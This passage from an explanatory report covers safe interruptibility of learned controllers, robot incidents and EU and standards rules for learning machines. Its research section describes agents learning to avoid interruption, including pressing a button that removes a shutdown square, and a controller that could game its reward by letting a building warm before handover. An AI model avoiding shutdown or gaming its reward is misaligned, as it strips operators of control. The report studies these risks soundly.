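To meet the last condition, the proof lets the program ignore some presses of the stop button, because a robot that was stopped every time it went out would never carry a box and could never learn what carrying one is worth. One schedule that satisfies the condition sets the probability of obeying a press to $1-c'/\log t$ after $t$ steps, with $c'$ between 0 and 1. A controller that decides every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year, so with $c'=1$ it would still ignore about one press in twelve after the first year. With $c'=0.1$ it would ignore fewer than one in a hundred. No plant should accept either rate. If operators stop the controller only occasionally, it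 can explore enough during the uninterrupted runs, so the button can work every time.

The result also applies only in the long run, and does not bound how much interruptions distort behaviour in the first month. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of it to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can always be made safe in this sense.

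Later work found the same split in other settings. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analysed what common algorithms learn when a supervisor changes their actions. Some ignore the changes, and others try to varying degrees to avoid those that reduce their reward. This is also relevant to cooling plants, because a building management system that alters a setting is modifying an action. When there are several learners, stopping one can change what all of them learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this problem. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the 2016 method works only if its schedule is slow enough. It proposes instead moving an interrupted robot's program into a simulation, where it keeps receiving readings and rewards as though it were still at work.

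*Safely Interruptible Agents* does not cover a robot that can reach its own off switch when the shutdown is part of its surroundings. *Parenting* (2019) describes a small grid world with a square that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the run, and a button that removes that square. An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal quickly learns to press the button. The paper instead trains the agent on a person's preferences between short clips of behaviour, and the person would not prefer a clip in which the agent avoids interruption. After 50 of these comparisons, the agent's policy did not include pressing the button in any of 100 trials. The Trane controller had no comparable button because its twelve settings did not include the switch that disabled it.

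Orseau and Armstrong assume at the outset that the reward is already correct, which is more troubling for a building. If the reward is correct, a controller should ignore its interruptions. But operators will often stop a controller because the reward or the limits left something out. If someone stops a safely interruptible controller for overheating a wing, it will overheat it again as soon as it is back in control, because it has learned nothing from the stop. Someone has to add the missing limit before re-enabling it. Alternatively, the controller can learn from overrides, as some methods cited in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) do. It may then learn that the wing should stay cool, or only that certain settings lead to an override.

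The learned controller in the Trane trials resembled Sarsa more than Q-learning here, because its networks learned from the energy use and temperatures actually recorded over the following 15 minutes. If the old rules took over within that time, the record could mix the effects of both controllers. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs from the data is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if the controller lowers the pipe pressure ten times and an operator steps in on three of them because a wing is getting hot, discarding those three leaves only the seven attempts that went well.

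Orseau and Armstrong left planned interruptions for future work. A controller that knows it will be switched off at midnight should leave the plant in good order. But if its reward stops at midnight and its horizon is long enough, it could save energy by letting the building warm up just before the handover and leaving the old rule-based controller to cool it down. In the Trane trials the controllers alternated daily, but a 15-minute horizon gave little opportunity for this.

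### Robots that people had to restrain

The best-known recent cases of people struggling to stop a machine involve humanoid robots, and the evidence does not show that learning caused any of them. In March 2026, a dancing robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, hit a table and sent chopsticks and condiments flying. Three employees held on to it while one repeatedly tried to shut it off through an app, according to SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026). The robot carried on for about another minute, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*.

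Haidilao told NBC that staff had brought the dancing robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, and that the limited space affected its movement. An employee quoted in The Daily Beast's *restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos* said that someone had pressed "crazy dance" in a tight space. The only damage was a few spilled sauces. The robot was remote-controlled and normally performed programmed moves, so if these accounts are right, it correctly carried out a command that was unsuitable for the space.

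An emergency stop should need one action by one person, but here several people wrestled with the dancing robot while a colleague used an app. Even a red button on its back would have been hard to reach between its swinging arms, and cutting the power could have made it fall onto a table of boiling soup.

A stand made it safer to switch off a Unitree H1 robot that began to flail in a Chinese factory in May 2025. Engineers had hung the robot from the stand, a common precaution in testing. The stand carried the robot's weight, so the robot could not topple when the power went off. Two people dodged the blows, and one of them steadied the stand and switched the robot off. heise's *Malfunction* reports that nobody was hurt. heise thought an error in the code was probably to blame. New Atlas repeated a YouTube channel's theory that the tether disturbed the robot's sense of balance, so it tried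 to correct a fall that was not happening. Unitree had confirmed neither explanation.

Two months later, a company that stages robot fights posted a video of another suspended H1 thrashing until the rig fell over. Cix Liv, who runs the fights, blamed human error, saying the team had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). If that policy was learned, this would be a clear case of distribution shift, since training to balance on a floor doesn't prepare a policy for hanging in the air. But nobody had independently verified the clip, and some people suspected a publicity stunt.

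### How thin the public record is

Incident databases do not settle such questions. The OECD's monitor, which collects press reports, covers the May case in *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025). The entry's AI-generated summary describes the robot as attacking an engineer and attributes this to a malfunction in its "auto-correction system". The entry classifies the event as an injury or harm to people, although heise reports that no one was injured. The auto-correction explanation is a theory from social media, but the entry records it as the cause, so anyone counting entries would count it as evidence.

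OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) has a similar weakness. It classifies the kick as a malfunction, but says the robot can imitate a person's movements in real time. If the robot was copying a person's kick, it would again have carried out a command correctly, but in the wrong place.

A search of the same monitor for learned controllers in live facilities turns up almost nothing. The closest entry, OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), describes how the erratic power demand of AI computing wears out batteries, generators and cooling units. The AI in that entry draws power from the facility but does not control it.

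This lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. The press may cover a flailing humanoid because it makes a good video, but an office two degrees too warm only leads to a call to the building manager, so an incident monitor built on press reports would never include it. The published trials are also short, and those with detailed results add up to roughly 180 days of learned control, with no reported injury or damaged equipment. If every day carries the same risk and no serious incident occurs in $n$ days, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ a day at 95% confidence. For 180 days, that upper limit is about one serious incident every two months.

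Longer deployments could narrow this range a great deal if their owners published what happened. The most useful data would probably be how many times control went back to the old rules and why, which every switch of this kind can record automatically. Gamble and Gao describe Google's system as safe and dependable but don't give this count. Luo and colleagues mention that the plant took control back from their controller, but not how often.

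## What standards and laws require

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require some manufacturers to keep records of how their learned controllers make safety decisions. They will have to show these records to the authorities, but not to anyone else. The regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, sets health and safety requirements for machines sold or put into use in the EU and includes rules for machines that learn.

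### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

These rules cover machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", a phrase the regulation does not define. A controller that retrains every night on site surely qualifies. A network that engineers train at the factory and then freeze is harder to classify. The European Union regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, exempt software from outside assessment if it cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense. The recitals justify the stricter treatment by citing dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network has most of these traits. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, warns that the phrase may cover much more than many technologists assume.

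For machines of this kind that operate with some autonomy, the control system must meet three requirements:

- It must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- If software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

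Control systems must keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

The rule about the defined task comes close to a legal ban on uncommanded behaviour. Engineers can check a machine's movement space by measuring it, but the limits of its task depend on how the manufacturer describes it. If a kitchen robot's task is "moving objects on the table", the robot policies that moved a bowl after a blank instruction stayed within it. A cooling plant's task might be "cooling the building with as little energy as possible", which would not clearly exclude the hot wing. Another rule may help more in the robot's case, because it generally allows a machine to start only when someone deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose. A remark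 picked up by a microphone would hardly count as operating such a control.

Manufacturers must also avoid designs that require long periods of concentrated monitoring, the problem Bainbridge described in 1983. Where relevant, a learning machine must show its operators what it is about to do and why. The risk assessment must cover any changes in the machine's behavior that the manufacturer intends and can foresee at the time of sale, as well as interactions between machines that work as a single whole. This could include interactions between several chillers sold as one plant, but not those with a battery that a tenant installs a year later.

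### Who checks the machine

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but a notified body must take part if a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirm this requirement.

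The outside assessment covers only the learned system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). If a robot packs boxes using a learned policy and a conventional laser scanner stops the arm when someone comes near, the policy needs no outside assessment. A self-evolving vision system would need one if it replaced the scanner.

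Under the same guidance, type-examination certificates are valid for at most five years. A safety component that retrains daily would go through about 1,825 versions in that time. The assessor would presumably have to approve the training procedure and the limits on what it can change, because approving one version would give little assurance about the next.

Manufacturers have asked for more time to comply. In the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), they warned that people may interpret and apply some of the requirements differently. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports that they wanted at least 24 more months for the AI provisions after the official interpretation was complete. The machine-tool association CECIMO also asked for a delay to the cybersecurity rules, including the software log, in its *Joint industry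 call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026). The construction-equipment association CECE reports in *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* that a few member states and a consumer association opposed an earlier request for delay. The Commission made no commitment, and amendments adopted in July 2026 left the starting date unchanged.

The manufacturers have a point about the interpretation. By 11 November 2026, ten weeks before the regulation was due to apply, the Commission had released four chapters of its official guide, but the editors had not yet agreed on the part about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

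### The AI Act, narrowed and postponed

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A facility's controller can be high-risk if it is a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure can include data centres, and the Act gives fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component. A controller can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, if that product needs outside assessment.

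In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed what counts as a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience no longer qualifies. But any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules just by describing its product as an energy saver. The same controller may be a safety component in a plant that ventilates an operating theatre, but probably isn't one where it could only make an office stuffy.

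The rules are less clear about damage to property. The general definition covers components whose failure endangers people or property, but the clause that brings optimisation software back into scope mentions only health and safety. It is therefore hard to say whether a controller that could ruin a hall of servers without hurting anyone is covered.

Under the Act, people must be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it in a safe state. It is unclear whether anyone can do this well for 3,456 decisions a day. The system must also log events automatically, and both the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A system may continue to learn after it is sold, and the resulting changes do not require a new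 assessment if the provider described them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

The EU postponed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies | Date before the July 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Same |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 |
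| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | None planned |

The last row reflects another change, in which the European Union stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Until those requirements apply, learning machines are subject only to the Machinery Regulation's existing rules. Some guidance does not yet reflect this change. For example, a sheet that the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery approved in 2025 still refers machinery assessors to the AI Act's own requirements.

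A supplier that lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. It is unclear from the text whether nightly retraining could count as such a change.

### Government guidance for operational technology

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners issued voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Its four principles are to understand AI and its risks, establish whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safety.

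The agencies call for stricter human oversight than much current practice provides. They hold people responsible for functional safety and advise that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for such equipment. They also warn that operators may lose manual skills as they come to rely on AI. Some building agents launched in 2026 offer an autonomous mode, which departs from the agencies' advice to keep a person in the loop when AI has active control. The mode does not necessarily conflict with their advice on safety, since changing an office setpoint is seldom a safety decision.

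For fail-safe operation, the agencies advise that an AI system be able to fail without disrupting the process it controls, and that owners include it in their incident response plans. The Trane trials had already met much of this advice, with a switch in the building management system and the old rules kept as a backup.

### What safety standards ask of a trained network

IEC 61508, the general standard behind the SIL ratings, covers both random failures and design mistakes. Parts wear out at random, and engineers can estimate how often. Design mistakes are *systematic*: they cause a failure every time the same conditions occur. Engineers can't estimate the rate of these mistakes from wear data, so the standard requires them to write down what the safety function must do, derive the design from those requirements, and trace each requirement through the code to a test.

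It is hard to show where a trained network implements a given requirement. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the line of code that closes a valve at 60°C, but no single weight in a network corresponds to that requirement. Often there is no written requirement to trace. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists both the use of AI to correct faults and software that reconfigures itself while running as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

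Testing alone is a poor substitute. By the same $3/n$ estimate as for the field trials, showing that a function meets the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours would take a failure-free test of $n$ hours, where

$$n\approx\frac{3}{10^{-6}}=3{,}000{,}000\ \text{hours}\approx 342\ \text{years}$$

A hundred identical plants could complete it in about three and a half years. But with nightly retraining, each version runs for only a day, and the plants soon differ because each learns from its own data.

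Safety engineers usually keep the learned part out of the safety function. IEC 61511, which applies IEC 61508 to refineries and other process plants, supports this separation. Under it, engineers may not assume that the ordinary controls will fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they build those controls to the safety standard. A learned controller that runs a process close to its threshold could exceed that rate, so engineers would need to estimate its effect separately.

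The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for safety functions such as stopping the arm or limiting its speed, whatever software plans the movements. A learned policy can therefore control the arm if conventional safety functions can restrain the arm's movements. The standard covers industrial settings, so it would not apply to a robot dancing in a restaurant.

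ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, covers the use of AI in functional safety. It divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first. They fall short for the second, but engineers can identify extra methods that provide the missing evidence. No known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A small, frozen network with a few inputs might belong to the second class, while a robot policy trained on thousands of hours of demonstrations would be much harder to justify.

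The report also classifies AI by its relation to the safety function. It distinguishes a controller that affects the safety system indirectly, for example by triggering it more often, from one that engineers have separated well enough to have no effect on it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, to turn this analysis into requirements.

EU law is more permissive than the 2010 standard because it allows learned safety functions if a notified body assesses them. But the assessor still needs evidence, and the law does not specify what evidence is enough.

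### One chiller controller, retrained daily

Suppose a software company adds a controller like the one in the Trane trials to the existing chillers of an office building in the EU. The controller chooses setpoints and retrains every night, but does not change the flow switches or high-temperature cutouts.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation | No | The controller performs no safety function |
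| Machinery Regulation's rule on the defined task | Probably not | It would apply if the chiller's manufacturer had built the controller in |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | No | An office is not critical infrastructure, and the controller only optimises performance |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Not directly | They concern safety systems, which the controller does not replace |
| December 2025 guidance | As advice only | It addresses critical infrastructure, but its advice on active control fits this case |

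Adding the controller could legally make the software company a manufacturer, but only if the change is a "substantial modification". The chiller's manufacturer must not have foreseen the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require new protection, such as a guard that requires changes to the existing safety controls. An energy-saving controller would not normally meet this test, and neither would retraining it each night.

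In a hospital, a ventilation controller whose failure could endanger patients may be a safety component under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower and covers only components designed or intended to perform a safety function, so the controller might not need outside assessment as machinery. Hospital ventilation is also not on the AI Act's list of critical infrastructure. The controller could therefore be a safety component under the Act without being subject to its high-risk duties.

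Responsibility for the office controller is mostly governed by laws that were not written for AI. The chiller's manufacturer is responsible for the chiller as sold. A revised EU directive on product liability covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and takes into account what a product learns after sale. Someone injured by a defective controller could claim compensation under the directive, but it does not cover discomfort or damage to property used only for business.

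If the controller let one wing get hot, the tenant would probably rely on the lease, and the landlord on the contract with the software company. An employer in that wing would also have a duty, because a 1989 EU directive requires suitable temperatures in workplaces, whatever controls the cooling. To settle who was at fault, the parties would need to know which limits were in force at the time and who had set them. None of the AI or machinery rules would require anyone to log this for an office controller.
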